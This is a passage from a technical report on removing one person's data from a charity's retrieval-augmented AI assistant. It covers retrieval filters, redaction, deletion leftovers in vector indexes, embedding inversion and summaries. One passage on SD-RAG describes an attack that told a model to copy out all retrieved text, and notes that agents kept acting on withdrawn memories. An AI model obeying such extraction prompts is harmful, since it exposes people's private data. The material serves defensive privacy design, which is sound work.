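Giving each tenant their own expert isn't realistic. FlexOlmo's seven added experts have roughly 4.3 billion parameters each, so a thousand tenants would need over 4 trillion, and a few pages of notes are far too little to train an expert. Smaller modules would take less space, but each would still have to learn from one person's notes. It is also unclear whether a module trained on Ben's report could combine it with Chloe's ownership record in another module, whereas a model with both notes in its context can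 use them together.

If the charity trained one module for every group of 50 tenants, and 2% of tenants opted out each month, about 64% of the modules would need retraining every month on average. With smaller groups, each module would need retraining less often, but the charity would have more modules to store and each would learn from less data.

Differential privacy can limit each person's influence on a model without removing anyone's data. If the training method protects each person with a strength of ε, then adding or leaving out all of Amina's data can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely. When ε is 0.1, that is a difference of about 10%, so the trained model would already be close to one that never had her data. The guarantee weakens as more people leave, and if 300 tenants opt out together, the limit becomes e³⁰, which is too large to be useful.

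The charity would also have to define correctly which data belongs to each person. If the software protected each document separately, ten notes from Amina would raise the limit from about 1.1 to 2.7, and Ben's description of his flatmate Farah would count only as Ben's data. Differential privacy also reduces accuracy. In an early experiment cited by OpenMined, accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 98.3% to 90%. Later methods did better on the same task, but recognising digits is much simpler than answering questions about tenants.

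That leaves the datastore as the only one of these designs that offers a practical way to remove one person's data. The charity's system is already similar, as long as it never trains a model on its notes. It can delete or block single entries in its own store, but to remove a person's data it has to find every entry that concerns them. The model may also have learned about tenants from data its developer collected elsewhere. There is probably little of this for most tenants, but there could be a good deal for a tenant who has been in the news.

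## How can one person's data be kept out of retrieval?

To honour Amina's opt-out, the charity needs a list of every chunk that concerns her and a filter that keeps those chunks away from the model. The filter is ordinary software, but the list is harder to get right because tenants talk about each other, so other tenants' data may also contain chunks about her.

### Finding the notes that concern someone

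Suppose four notes are about Amina. She gave the charity one herself. In another, Ben mentions that "Ameena" on his street has the same damp. A caseworker wrote a third about "the tenant at 9 Mill Lane", where Amina lives alone. The fourth is a survey response filed under the code T-417. A text search for "Amina" might find none of them, not even the one she gave, since people rarely use their own names when they describe their problems.

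The charity can combine four methods:

| Method | How it works | What it finds here |
|---|---|---|
| Author tag | The charity records who gave each note when it arrives | Amina's own note, and the survey response if the charity kept the key to its codes |
| Subject tag | A caseworker lists everyone the note concerns | Any of the four, if the caseworker recognises her and takes the time |
| Name detection | Software marks names, addresses and codes in the text | "Ameena", "9 Mill Lane" and "T-417", but not whom they refer to |
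| Record linkage | Software compares those details with the client list | Probably the notes with "Ameena" and the address |

Record linkage weighs the evidence that a record is about a particular person. Assume the charity has 2,000 clients, and that a name this close to Amina's would appear in 90% of notes about her and 0.5% of notes about other clients. Assume the street would match in 80% of notes about her and 1% of notes about others. The name then multiplies the odds that the note is about Amina by 180, and the street multiplies them by 80. If the two details are independent, together they multiply the odds by 14,400. The odds were 1 to 1,999 before reading the note and are now about 7 to 1, a probability of 88%. If relatives share her surname and street, the details are not independent and the calculation overstates the strength of the match.

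An 88% match is enough to hide a note but not to delete it, because the note may be about another tenant. The charity could set a low threshold for hiding chunks immediately and have a caseworker check each one before erasing it.

The software should detect mentions of people before it splits notes into chunks. If Amina's name appears in one chunk and only "she" appears in the next, a detector that processes each chunk separately will miss that the second chunk is about her.

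Error rates from news articles or hospital records are a poor guide to a charity's notes, so the charity should measure the error rate on its own notes. Caseworkers can read a random sample, mark every mention of a client, and count how many the software missed. Even if the software found all 300 mentions in a sample, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1%.

### Keeping authors attached to their text

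Data often starts out with author tags that are lost in later processing. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) describes software that preserves them. It takes authorship from a source that already records it, such as Wikipedia's edit history, and carries it through to the finished dataset, but it doesn't work out who wrote a text. Xue designed the software for training datasets, but a document store has the same problem.

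The system keeps three linked lists: authors, the sections of source text they contributed to, and the output records made from those sections. To withdraw an author, the operator marks their entry in the first list. Later queries follow the links and leave out every record that depends on that person. With about 220,000 records, marking an author took 22 milliseconds. The operator can also withdraw one section or one line, which would suit a tenant who wants to withdraw one note and keep the rest.

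In a test on 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia, one contributor's withdrawal affected 99 records, while a bot had contributed to 7,953. For all four contributors tested, every affected record came from a section with several authors, so each withdrawal also removed other people's work.

Editing can break the links, because the software identifies each record by a code computed from its exact text. Xue tested a repair step by changing 10% of the lines, deleting 5% and adding 5% new ones. The software first looked for unchanged lines, then matched the rest to old lines with similar embeddings. Xue reports that this recovered 96% to 98% of the links, but the figure includes all matches, whether or not they are correct. In the test with 100,000 lines, about 10,000 had changed but the similarity step matched 13,222, so it apparently linked about 3,000 new lines to sources they didn't come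 from. At the charity, the same mistake could file Ben's new complaint under Amina's name and hide it when she opts out.

Author tags alone would also miss Ben's remark about "Ameena", because Ben is its author.

### When a passage concerns several people

Ben reports in his note that 12 Mill Lane was never repaired and adds that his flatmate Farah has asthma. If Farah opts out, the charity could hide the whole chunk, but the assistant would also lose Ben's report. The charity could instead cut the sentence about Farah and make a new embedding from the remaining text. Replacing her name with "my flatmate" would do little to hide her identity if Ben has only one flatmate.

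Hiding whole chunks removes more data when each chunk mentions many people. If 5% of clients opt out and every chunk concerns one client, the assistant loses 5% of its chunks. If every chunk concerns four clients, it loses about 19%, assuming people opt out independently. Smaller chunks reduce this loss, but they also separate facts that the model has to process together.

A sensible routine would be to hide the whole chunk on the day of the request, then have a caseworker edit it and restore what is left. Sometimes nothing would be left, for example if Ben's note consisted only of what Farah had told him about her health.

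Removing a name is also different from removing a person's data. Suppose the charity changes Amina's note to "A tenant said that Rook Properties ignored repairs." If nobody could identify her from that sentence, it may no longer be personal data. But the assistant would still fail the never-stored comparison, because it would have her complaint.

### Filtering before or after the search

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted the protections by where they apply: the source documents, the vector database, the retrieved chunks or the answer. They see retrieval as the last chance to protect data before the model writes its answer. It is also a place to balance privacy against usefulness, because anonymising documents earlier can make them harder to search. This is a good argument for protecting confidential material at retrieval when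 some users may see it, but a weaker one after Amina opts out, because her data shouldn't then be used in the search at all.

The charity can filter notes as early as ingestion, when they enter the store. It can check each new note against its list of people who have opted out and leave out the passages about them. To do this, it has to keep enough information about Amina to recognise her. Filtering at ingestion doesn't remove chunks already in the index, so the charity must delete those or filter them out of each search.

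The order of searching and filtering matters. Suppose the assistant passes two chunks to the model, and a caseworker asks which landlords have ignored repairs. The similarity scores are:

| Note | Score |
|---|---|
| Amina: Rook Properties ignored repairs | 0.90 |
| Ben: 12 Mill Lane was never repaired | 0.81 |
| Chloe: Rook Properties owns 12 Mill Lane | 0.55 |
| Hamid: dispute about a deposit | 0.40 |

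If the software filters after the search, it finds Amina's and Ben's notes, removes Amina's, and passes on only Ben's, which isn't enough for the model to name a landlord. If the software filters before the search, it ranks only Ben's, Chloe's and Hamid's notes. Ben's and Chloe's rank in the top two, and the assistant names Rook Properties.

Both filters keep Amina's note from reaching the model. With the later filter, the note still changes the answer because it takes the place that Chloe's note would have had. Only the earlier filter produces the same result as never storing Amina's note.

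Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* notes that filtering after the search can miss valid results when few documents pass the filter or the search returns only a few. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* warns that this method may return significantly fewer results than requested. An opt-out filter usually removes very little, so such shortfalls should be rare overall. They will be most common on subjects the person who opted out talked about, where their notes rank highest. Retrieving 20 chunks, filtering them and keeping the best two would solve the problem unless the filter removed more than 18.

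A smaller problem with filtering first is that, in some designs, the search may still pass through Amina's embedding on its way to Ben's, even though it can't return hers. This can happen in an approximate search, which large systems often use and which moves through a network of similar embeddings instead of checking them all. Microsoft applies its earlier filter during this kind of search. An exact search avoids the problem by comparing the question with every permitted chunk. Elastic's *vector search filtering* suggests exact search when fewer than 10,000 documents pass the filter, which would cover many small charities.

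### Word counts from hidden notes

Systems that also match keywords have another way for a hidden note to affect the ranking. Keyword search gives rare words more weight than common ones, and to do this it counts how many documents contain each word. A basic version of the formula appears in work by Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*:

weight of a word = 1 + log(N / (d + 1))

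N is the number of documents in the index, and d is the number that contain the word. Suppose the charity has 1,000 notes and only Amina's and Ben's mention asbestos. With natural logarithms, the weight of "asbestos" is about 6.8, but it would be about 7.2 without Amina's note. If the software hides her note but keeps counting it, Ben's note gets a lower score for "asbestos" than it should, which could keep it out of the context.

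According to Elastic's *Security limitations*, the document-level filter in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, never returns a restricted document but leaves the statistics for the whole index unchanged, so a user can still count how many hidden documents contain a particular word. Wang, Grubbs and colleagues showed that outsiders could exploit such statistics on real services where many customers shared an index, including GitHub.

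At the charity, an extra count for "asbestos" reveals almost nothing about Amina, but one for a rare surname or diagnosis could reveal more. The charity could rebuild the keyword index without her chunks or, as the researchers suggest, take word frequencies from public text. Searching by embeddings alone would avoid these counts but make names and addresses harder to find.

### Steering the search away from a topic

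All these filters need a list of chunks. In *C²U in RAG*, Duan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to suppress unwanted material without such a list. The operator supplies about 20 examples of the unwanted concept. The software compares their average embedding with that of ordinary material to find the direction that leads away from the concept. When a question's embedding is close to the concept, the software rotates that embedding by up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in that direction before searching. The stored documents and their embeddings stay the same.

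Duan and colleagues tested this on five collections and four embedding models. The share of questions about the unwanted concept that returned at least one unwanted document in the top five fell from 94.73% to 90.48%. Results for unrelated questions got no worse on average. The drop depended heavily on the embedding model, ranging from 2 to 14 percentage points on Amazon reviews. The strongest of the other methods they adapted for comparison produced an average drop of 48 points, but on film descriptions it increased the share of unrelated questions that returned unwanted documents by 25 points.

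Most of the concepts were broad, such as a film genre or a research topic, so the results may not carry over to one tenant. But the method still finds unwanted material for nine in ten relevant questions, so it can't honour an opt-out. Duan and colleagues describe it as suppression, with no guarantee about the answers. It might still reduce the harm from chunks that the charity failed to tag.

### Redacting chunks before the model reads them

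Redaction could keep Ben's report and remove the mention of Farah's asthma. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) redacts text after the search and before the main model writes its answer. The operator writes rules in ordinary language, such as hiding patients' names. The software attaches each rule to the chunks most similar to it, and a separate call to a language model applies the rules to the retrieved text. This call doesn't include the user's question, so a malicious question can't stop the model from applying the rules.

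One version replaces sensitive words with placeholders, and another rephrases the text. The researchers compared both with the usual approach, which puts the full text and the rules into the same prompt as the question. They ran the tests on short artificial articles with two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer complies with. Completeness measures how well an answer covers the permitted facts.

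| Method | Privacy | Completeness | Privacy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the main prompt | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Rephrasing | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Placeholders | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Redaction clearly works better than instructing the main model not to reveal information. But even the placeholder version broke about 17% of the relevant rules without any attack. The true share could be higher, because the test only checked for particular words, such as a doctor's name, and an answer can identify someone without those words.

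Redaction may also reduce answer quality more than it appears to. In the attack, the researchers told the model to copy out everything it had received. These copies scored about 0.58 for completeness even though they didn't answer the question. Redaction removed most of the margin by which proper answers exceeded that score. In a separate test, the researchers searched summaries of the articles instead of the original chunks. Privacy rose from 0.74 to 0.81, but completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.53.

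Redacting names after the search can still reveal whom the data is about, and a better redactor wouldn't fix this. Suppose a caseworker asks, "What did Amina complain about?" The search uses her name to find her note. The software then removes the name, and the assistant replies that a tenant complained about ignored repairs. The caseworker knows that the tenant is Amina. Al Masoud and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a similar example about police records.

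The charity could prevent this by redacting the note before indexing it and replacing the old embedding, so that the search would have no name to match. This would also save time, since SD-RAG needs at least one extra model call for every answer.

### Filtering the finished answer

The last place to filter is the answer itself. A Google patent application by Zhu, Li and Nyberg (2026), *Modification of responsive content that is generated using generative model(s)*, describes a system for people who opt out after a model has finished training. The system stores their text in short segments and compares each new answer with those segments. If an answer is close enough to a stored segment, the system changes the answer before the user sees it. The application does not show that Google uses the system.

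One way to measure closeness is to count how many characters must change to turn one segment into the other. Suppose Amina's note contains "Rook ignored repairs" and the assistant writes "Rook ignored all repairs". The difference is three letters, only 17% of the 18 in Amina's phrase, so a filter would probably catch the match. If the assistant wrote "Rook left faults unfixed for months", the filter would probably miss it, although the meaning is almost the same. The application also allows the system to store hashes, short codes computed from the text, to avoid keeping a readable copy. With an ordinary hash, however, any change of wording would prevent a match.

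The filter can also remove too much. If Ben independently told the charity that "Rook ignored repairs", the filter would block his words because they match Amina's. In one version of Google's design, the model reads documents belonging to people who have opted out, and the system checks the answer against those documents afterwards, so their data could still affect the answer through a paraphrase or a conclusion.

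Blocking a name is simpler but cruder. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (Vilella and Ruffo, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT once returned an error whenever users asked about "David Mayer". Some users guessed that a man of that name had asked OpenAI to remove his data. OpenAI said the cause was a technical fault, but the error had already drawn attention to the name.

An output filter is most useful as a second check on a retrieval filter. It is also one of the few ways to block facts the model learned in training.

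### "Withheld" and "unknown"

If someone asks the assistant whether Amina has complained about her landlord and it replies that this information is withheld, it reveals that the charity has a record. A user who asked about every tenant in a building could work out which ones had complained and then opted out. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, call this leak an existence side channel. They propose giving the same reply in every case that must look the same, whether the record is hidden, lost or never existed.

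The reply has to be true in each case. It could be "I have no information I can use to answer that", but not "Amina has never complained", because the charity may have lawfully kept her note for a court case.

The same leak can occur without the word "withheld". A placeholder in a redacted note shows that something is missing. A list of one source also shows this if users normally see two, which is another reason to filter before the search.

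With a uniform reply, the caseworker can't tell a landlord with no complaints from one whose only complainant has opted out. The charity could put the same notice under every answer, explaining that the assistant doesn't have access to all tenants' notes. Because the notice never changes, nobody can learn anything about a particular tenant from it.

### How quickly an opt-out takes effect

The filter can start working seconds after a caseworker adds Amina to the list of opted-out people if the software reads that list for every question, but if it updates its tags overnight, the assistant can go on using her note all day. Often the slowest step will be waiting for someone to read Amina's email or decide which "Ameena" Ben meant. The charity can shorten the delay by immediately hiding everything with her author tag and looking for other mentions afterwards.

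She may also opt out while the assistant is preparing an answer. Suppose the assistant puts her note in the context at 10:00:00, a caseworker records her opt-out at 10:00:02, and the answer is ready at 10:00:05. In He and Yu's design, the software records which version of the store it used and checks whether that version is still current just before releasing the answer. If the store has changed, the software either starts again or, where the rules allow, labels the answer as based on earlier records. After an opt-out, the charity should have the software start again, because a labelled answer would still use her note. For an agent that works for hours, the software would need to repeat this check at every step.

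He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they had written by hand. The software correctly blocked 19 statements and correctly allowed the other five. A simpler version that only checked source tags let through 18 of the 19. The test didn't involve a language model, so it doesn't show whether software could recognise such statements in ordinary text.

Keyword indexes can also delay full removal. Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents* explains that Lucene, the search library inside Elasticsearch, at first only marks a document as deleted. Searches skip it immediately, but its words stay in the statistics used for ranking until Lucene merges that part of the index with others. In an older test that replaced random documents in an index of 100 million, the number of deleted documents awaiting removal settled between 35% and 60% of the number of live ones. Elastic designed the test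 as a worst case and considers the effect on ranking usually minor. Forcing an immediate clean-up is slow for an index that size but should be easy for a charity's.

### Does exclusion need attribution?

A chunk that is kept out of the search or the context can't influence the answer, so the charity can exclude Amina's data without computing attribution scores, even if it rents its model.

The guarantee can be stated exactly. Suppose the charity has marked a set of chunks as Amina's, and three conditions hold:

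1. The software removes the marked chunks before it ranks anything.
2. It calculates the ranking, including any word counts, from the remaining chunks alone.
3. Every route from the store to the model passes through the filter, including an agent's tools and any files it can open.

The content of the marked chunks then can't affect any answer that the assistant starts after the filter takes effect. Rewriting or deleting those chunks would not change the probability of any possible answer. If only the third condition holds, the charity can claim only that the model never received the marked text. That claim is weaker because text can affect an answer without reaching the model. In the search for two notes, Amina's note never reached the model but still removed Rook Properties from the answer.

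The guarantee covers only marked chunks, which may not include all of Amina's data. It doesn't cover Ben's remark about "Ameena" if the charity failed to tag it, copies and summaries made before she opted out, or anything the model learned about her in training.

Tracing becomes useful again if an answer mentions Amina a week after her opt-out. The charity should first read the chunks that were in the context. If there are only a few, a caseworker can probably find the untagged mention without an attribution score. If no chunk refers to her, the caseworker should check the rest of the context, such as earlier messages, before suspecting the model's training data.

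## What remains after a person's source records are deleted?

Suppose the charity has found all of Amina's chunks and deleted them from the document store. The assistant may have used them for months, and its software will have made other things from them:

| Place | What may remain | What complete deletion takes |
|---|---|---|
| Database file | The text of the deleted row | Overwriting the freed space |
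| Vector index | An embedding, from which software can sometimes recover words | Removing the embedding and repairing or rebuilding the index |
| Summaries | Her complaint, in the model's words | Deleting each summary or rewriting it from the other notes |
| Knowledge graph | Facts, matched names and conclusions that relied on her note | Rechecking everything that relied on it |
| Saved answers | Answers written with her note in the context | Deleting them and answering again if someone asks |
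| Agent memory | Facts the assistant noted for itself, and whatever it later wrote from them | Following the chain to its end |
| Logs | Questions, retrieved text and answers | Removing the text or the entry |
| Backups | All of the above, as of the backup date | Letting the backups expire or destroying the key to them |

A filter that looks for Amina's tag will miss most of the data the software made from her note unless the software copied the tag to all of it.

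### Deleted rows and embeddings

Databases often mark a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, deleted 35 messages from a SQLite database and found the text of all 35 still in the file. They also read the code of mem0, an open-source memory system for AI agents, and found that its delete command copies the old text of a memory into a history table.

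Vector indexes can also retain embeddings after the source records are deleted. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into the vector database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them with its normal delete command. ChromaDB then returned nothing for those passages, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from its index file. The type of FAISS index they tested had no delete command. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings remained, but the researchers couldn't extract them to confirm it.

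A program called Vec2Text can sometimes turn an embedding back into readable text. It guesses a passage, computes the guess's embedding, and revises the guess until its embedding is close to the original. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of places from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. They also recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth, from embeddings of 1,000 artificial patient records.

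Recovery was much worse on real hospital notes. They scored about 0.005 for overlap with the original wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.207 for Wikipedia. Training the program on medical text raised the score to 0.232 for the notes included in that test. Text recovered from OpenAI embeddings scored only 0.02. The main tests used an embedding model that already has a Vec2Text program, so they don't show how much an attacker could learn from the charity's index. But an old copy of the index could become more readable as these programs improve.

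### How a vector index deletes an entry

Large vector databases run approximate searches by following links in a graph of neighbouring embeddings, commonly a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graph. Removing an embedding can break routes to others.

Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, compare three ways of handling this:

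- **Logical deletion** marks the entry and leaves it in the graph. Searches still pass through it but drop it from the results.
- **Physical deletion** removes the entry and every link to it.
- **Rebuilding** makes a new graph from the remaining entries.

Logical deletion was the fastest, but searches became less accurate with each round of deletions and additions. With physical deletion, accuracy fell somewhat and then levelled off. Rebuilding kept accuracy highest but took the most work when deletions came in small, frequent batches.

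Many systems combine these methods. *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) describes marking entries as the most common approach, and its own design removes marked entries once they exceed a threshold such as 1% of the index. *ANNLib* (2026), a programming library for such indexes, follows the earlier FreshDiskANN system, which marks entries first and later removes them in a batch, linking their neighbours to each other. These schedules suit search quality better than they suit opt-outs. With 100,000 chunks and a 1% threshold, Amina's three chunks could stay in the graph until about a thousand others were also marked.

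A small charity can avoid all this by using exact search, which needs no graph, or by rebuilding its index after each opt-out.

### Did Ghost Echoes find a trace of the deleted record?

After the embedding is deleted, the links that formed around it could still affect searches. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) say in *Ghost Echoes* that they have measured this effect. They are from the same college as the *Ghost Vectors* group, and the two papers share an author. *Ghost Echoes* correctly defines complete deletion by comparison with a system that never stored the embedding, but its main experiment makes a different comparison.

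In one experiment, researchers put 500 artificial health records into ChromaDB, chose 18 to delete, and ran the test with three random set-ups. For each chosen record, they found a query that ranked it first. They averaged the embeddings of the top five results, deleted the record, ran the query again and measured how far the average had moved. The median shift was 0.152. As a control, they deleted a similar record from outside the top five, and the median shift was 0.041. Deleting the chosen record caused the larger shift in 53 of 54 trials.

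Any search engine would behave this way. If the first of five results disappears, another record takes the last place and the average changes. Their own worked example, which uses three results instead of five, makes this clear:

| | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1) | (0.800, 0.233) |
| After | (0.7, 0.4), (0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.6) | (0.667, 0.367) |

Mukkuzhi and colleagues attribute the shift of 0.188 to the deleted record's old links, but an exact search over a plain list, which has no links, would give the same number.

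When one of five records is replaced and the other four stay the same, the average moves by one-fifth of the distance between the old record and its replacement. The main result, a shift of 0.152, therefore requires a distance of 0.76, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.71 for embeddings of length 1. That similarity is ordinary for two records from the same collection, so replacement alone could explain the whole shift.

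The control doesn't rule this out, because deleting a record outside the top five removes nothing from the list and so can't cause the same replacement. A fairer control would have deleted another of the top five records.

Rebuilding the index provides the strongest evidence against Mukkuzhi and colleagues' interpretation. After a rebuild from the surviving records, the median shift was still 0.1522, with the same confidence interval to four decimal places, so old links aren't causing the shift. Apart from random choices and the order of insertion, an index built only from the surviving records is the one that would have existed without the deleted record, yet Mukkuzhi and colleagues conclude that rebuilding can't restore it.

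The proposed repair restores the links that existed before the record arrived, and it reportedly cuts the shift to 0.0012. That figure also seems doubtful. If the other four results stay the same, a shift that small would require the replacement to be almost identical to the deleted record, so it is hard to see how repairing links could produce such a shift on the same measure.

Deleting the control record should have left the top five unchanged, but the results shifted by 0.041. The paper uses this shift only as a baseline, but it could be a real effect of the graph and is worth following up.

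With 500 records, the researchers could easily test this directly by building one index that receives the record and then deletes it, and another that never receives it, then sending both the same queries. They call the second index unobservable, which is true of a company's live system but not of a laboratory copy. *Ghost Vectors* comes closer to this test by comparing records marked as deleted with records actually removed, and reports that 95% of the result lists differed. But its queries were aimed at the deleted records, so the lists may have differed because hiding the marked records after the search left some lists a result short.

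If Amina's note used to rank first, the charity's search results are supposed to change when she opts out. The experiment shows that someone who saved the earlier results could notice that a record is gone, but no method of deletion can prevent that.

### Would a history-independent index be enough?

A data structure is history-independent if its stored form depends only on its current contents, not on what it held before or when items were added. An ordinary HNSW graph isn't history-independent, because each new entry affects the links made after it. Removing Amina's embedding therefore doesn't undo the choices the software made about other links while the embedding was in the graph.

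Some indexes sort embeddings into groups using fixed random rules that don't depend on the rest of the collection, so deleting one entry doesn't move the others. *Unfolded Self-Reconstruction LSH* (2023) compares indexes of this kind with ones that learn their groups from the data. The learned indexes had to be retrained after each deletion and took far longer. The paper's own index only has to recalculate the average length of the remaining embeddings.

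With such an index, or an exact search, the charity's search could pass the never-stored comparison if the word counts and other ranking data also came only from the remaining notes. Rebuilding an HNSW graph would also work, as long as the insertion order and random choices didn't depend on Amina's note. The rebuilt graph might differ from the one the charity would have built if it had never stored her note, but it would come from the same range of possible graphs.

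Even with a history-independent index, the assistant could still retain Amina's complaint after her note is deleted. A summary in the store might repeat the complaint, and the index would then include that summary. A caseworker might also have read an answer based on her note and written a new note about it. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes formal deletion guarantees, including history independence, and concludes that applying them across summaries, indexes and backups together is still an open problem.

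### Summaries that outlive their sources

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) applies the never-stored comparison directly to summaries. The researchers gave an AI agent a memory containing an invented secret code, summarized that memory, and deleted the original message. They put a second agent through the same steps with a harmless message in place of the code, then asked both agents for the code.

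Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the exact code for 68% of 200 invented users, and for 64% of another 200 whose details followed unfamiliar patterns. Agents that had never received a code gave none. When the memory held separate messages but no summary, deleting the message also reduced recovery to zero.

Models could also recover a code stored in pieces. In another test, the memory held the code's three parts separately, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the set of users. When one part was missing, they never produced the full code but often revealed the other two parts. A search of the charity's files for Amina's exact words could miss remnants like these.

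Saleh and colleagues then used the recorded lineage of each summary to remove every summary that had used the deleted message. If other messages had also contributed to a summary, the software wrote a new one from those. Recovery fell to zero in every case they tested.

That result shows less than it seems to, as the researchers acknowledge. The software had a complete record of every summary's sources, and the "summary" in the main experiment was just the original messages joined word for word, so deleting it removed the only remaining copy. The test confirms that the procedure works when the record of sources is complete, but it doesn't show how often real systems have complete records, or what happens when a model has paraphrased the text.

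Automatic scoring can miss data that appears in a model's replies. The software that scored the answers expected the code in a particular format. Because the formats didn't match, two of the models officially scored zero, although about three-quarters of their replies in one test contained the code. A charity that checks for Amina's data automatically should therefore also read some of the replies.

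### When to delete a summary and when to rebuild it

Suppose the assistant has summarised the three notes as "Rook Properties has ignored repairs, including at 12 Mill Lane." The lineage of this summary is Amina, Ben and Chloe. When Amina opts out, the charity should withdraw the summary immediately and have the model write a new one from Ben's and Chloe's notes. The new summary may well name Rook Properties again. If the old summary used only Amina's notes, the charity should delete it without replacing it.

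The model must write the new summary without access to the old one, or Amina's complaint could return. If the software had used the old summary to write a monthly report, the charity would have to rebuild that report after rebuilding the summary. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes a system called DeLLM that regenerates summaries this way. It also warns against adding summaries to the context too freely, because every later message the model writes with a summary in its context depends on all of that summary's sources.

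All of this depends on the software recording the right sources. Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of recording them. One lists everything that was in the context when the model wrote the memory. The other lists only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the memory's, in the hope that the model used those three.

Researchers hid 35 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a small model write summaries and facts from the conversations. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched for what remained, assuming an attacker had every file and all the current keys.

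| Deletion method | Secrets with something left | Items erased |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the messages and mark their embeddings | 35 | 35 |
| Encrypt each item separately and destroy the messages' keys | 22 | 35 |
| Also erase memories linked by similarity | 3 | 56 |
| Also erase memories written with the message in view | 0 | 526 |

"Something left" includes cases where only the topic survived, such as the fact that someone had mentioned a door code. Only the topic survived for all three secrets in the third row. The model had included it in a summary, but the similarity method hadn't linked the summary to the message. With a larger model, the similarity method missed 13 of 71 secrets. So a missing link usually means that part of a person's data stays in use and the records won't show it.

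Listing the whole context avoids this, for the same reason that labelling an answer with everyone in its context does, but it erases far more. If each source has a probability p of being deleted and a memory depends on f sources, the chance that the memory has to go is

1 − (1 − p)^f

In the larger test, memories that the model wrote from whole conversations and earlier summaries depended on 182 messages on average. Deleting a random 1% of messages erased 73% of these memories. When the model instead wrote each memory from four consecutive messages, without seeing earlier summaries, the deletions erased 3.8%. These memories also led to better answers in a test with the smaller model, and rewriting the erased ones from the surviving messages reversed most of the loss caused by the deletions.

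For the charity, f is the number of tenants behind a summary. If 5% of tenants opt out, the charity would have to rebuild about 64% of summaries that cover 20 tenants each. Summaries that cover fewer tenants would need rebuilding less often, but Ben's and Chloe's notes might end up in different summaries, and then neither summary would name a landlord. The experiment didn't measure this drawback.

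### Cleaning a knowledge graph

A summary doesn't come with a formula like a + bc, so the charity would have to rewrite it to find out whether it survives Amina's opt-out. Choudhary stored alternative sets of evidence for a graph of medical abstracts, and these can take the place of such a formula. The model had to list the sets each time it added an item, and Choudhary calls these lists receipts.

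Journals had retracted 61 of the 300 abstracts. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of test searches returned something that no longer had support. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers, as current systems do, reduced this to 28.0%. Most of the unsupported results were conclusions and summaries built on those facts. The equivalent in the charity's graph would be deleting "Amina complained about Rook Properties" but leaving "Rook Properties is a negligent landlord".

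Choudhary checked the receipts by removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Receipts for narrow claims, such as that two names refer to the same thing, matched this check in 68% of cases after the retractions and 85% after a second kind of deletion. Receipts for summaries matched about a third of the time, and every error was a summary that was kept when it should have been removed. These two tests included few summaries, but ten further deletions gave 109 clear cases, of which 41% were errors of this kind.

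Much of the problem came from using one list for a whole summary, because facts that supported a single sentence could prevent the entire summary from being deleted. When the model gave separate evidence for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%, and the software could keep 33 of 35 affected summaries by cutting individual sentences. The average sentence also shrank from 16 words to about 7. The simpler policy of deleting every affected summary also worked well. Together with the other receipts, it reduced bad search results to 0.4% after the retractions.

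Choudhary also tried rebuilding the graph. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. Choudhary therefore argues that rebuilding does not repair the graph. Random variation does hide what a particular paper contributed, but a graph built without Amina's note still meets the never-stored comparison, because it is one of the graphs the charity could have had without her. However, rebuilding also changes everyone else's entries.

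If the model learned a fact in training, it may still support an item that none of the remaining documents support. This limit of the five-question check matters more for opt-outs than for retractions. Choudhary says that erasure requests need a check against the sources themselves, which a person could do for groups this small.

### When the assistant keeps its own memory

An agent can make deletion harder by saving what it has read. In AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues sometimes let the agent save a code that it had recovered from a leftover summary. Among 76 cases where Qwen had recovered the code, a new session produced it again in 64 when the agent had saved nothing and in all 76 when it had saved the code. Saving made little difference for the other two models. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact code prevented new copies, but the summary still contained it.

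Some systems only tell the agent not to use a fact. In their survey, Lin, Wang and Zhang describe one, Reglos, that responds to a request to forget by adding a marker and instructing the model to avoid the subject. Tests of such a system can show that the agent stays silent, but not whether the fact remains in summaries, embeddings and backups. The survey also cites a test in which a filter blocked a withdrawn rule, but the agent kept acting on the rule because it had already written it into other memories.

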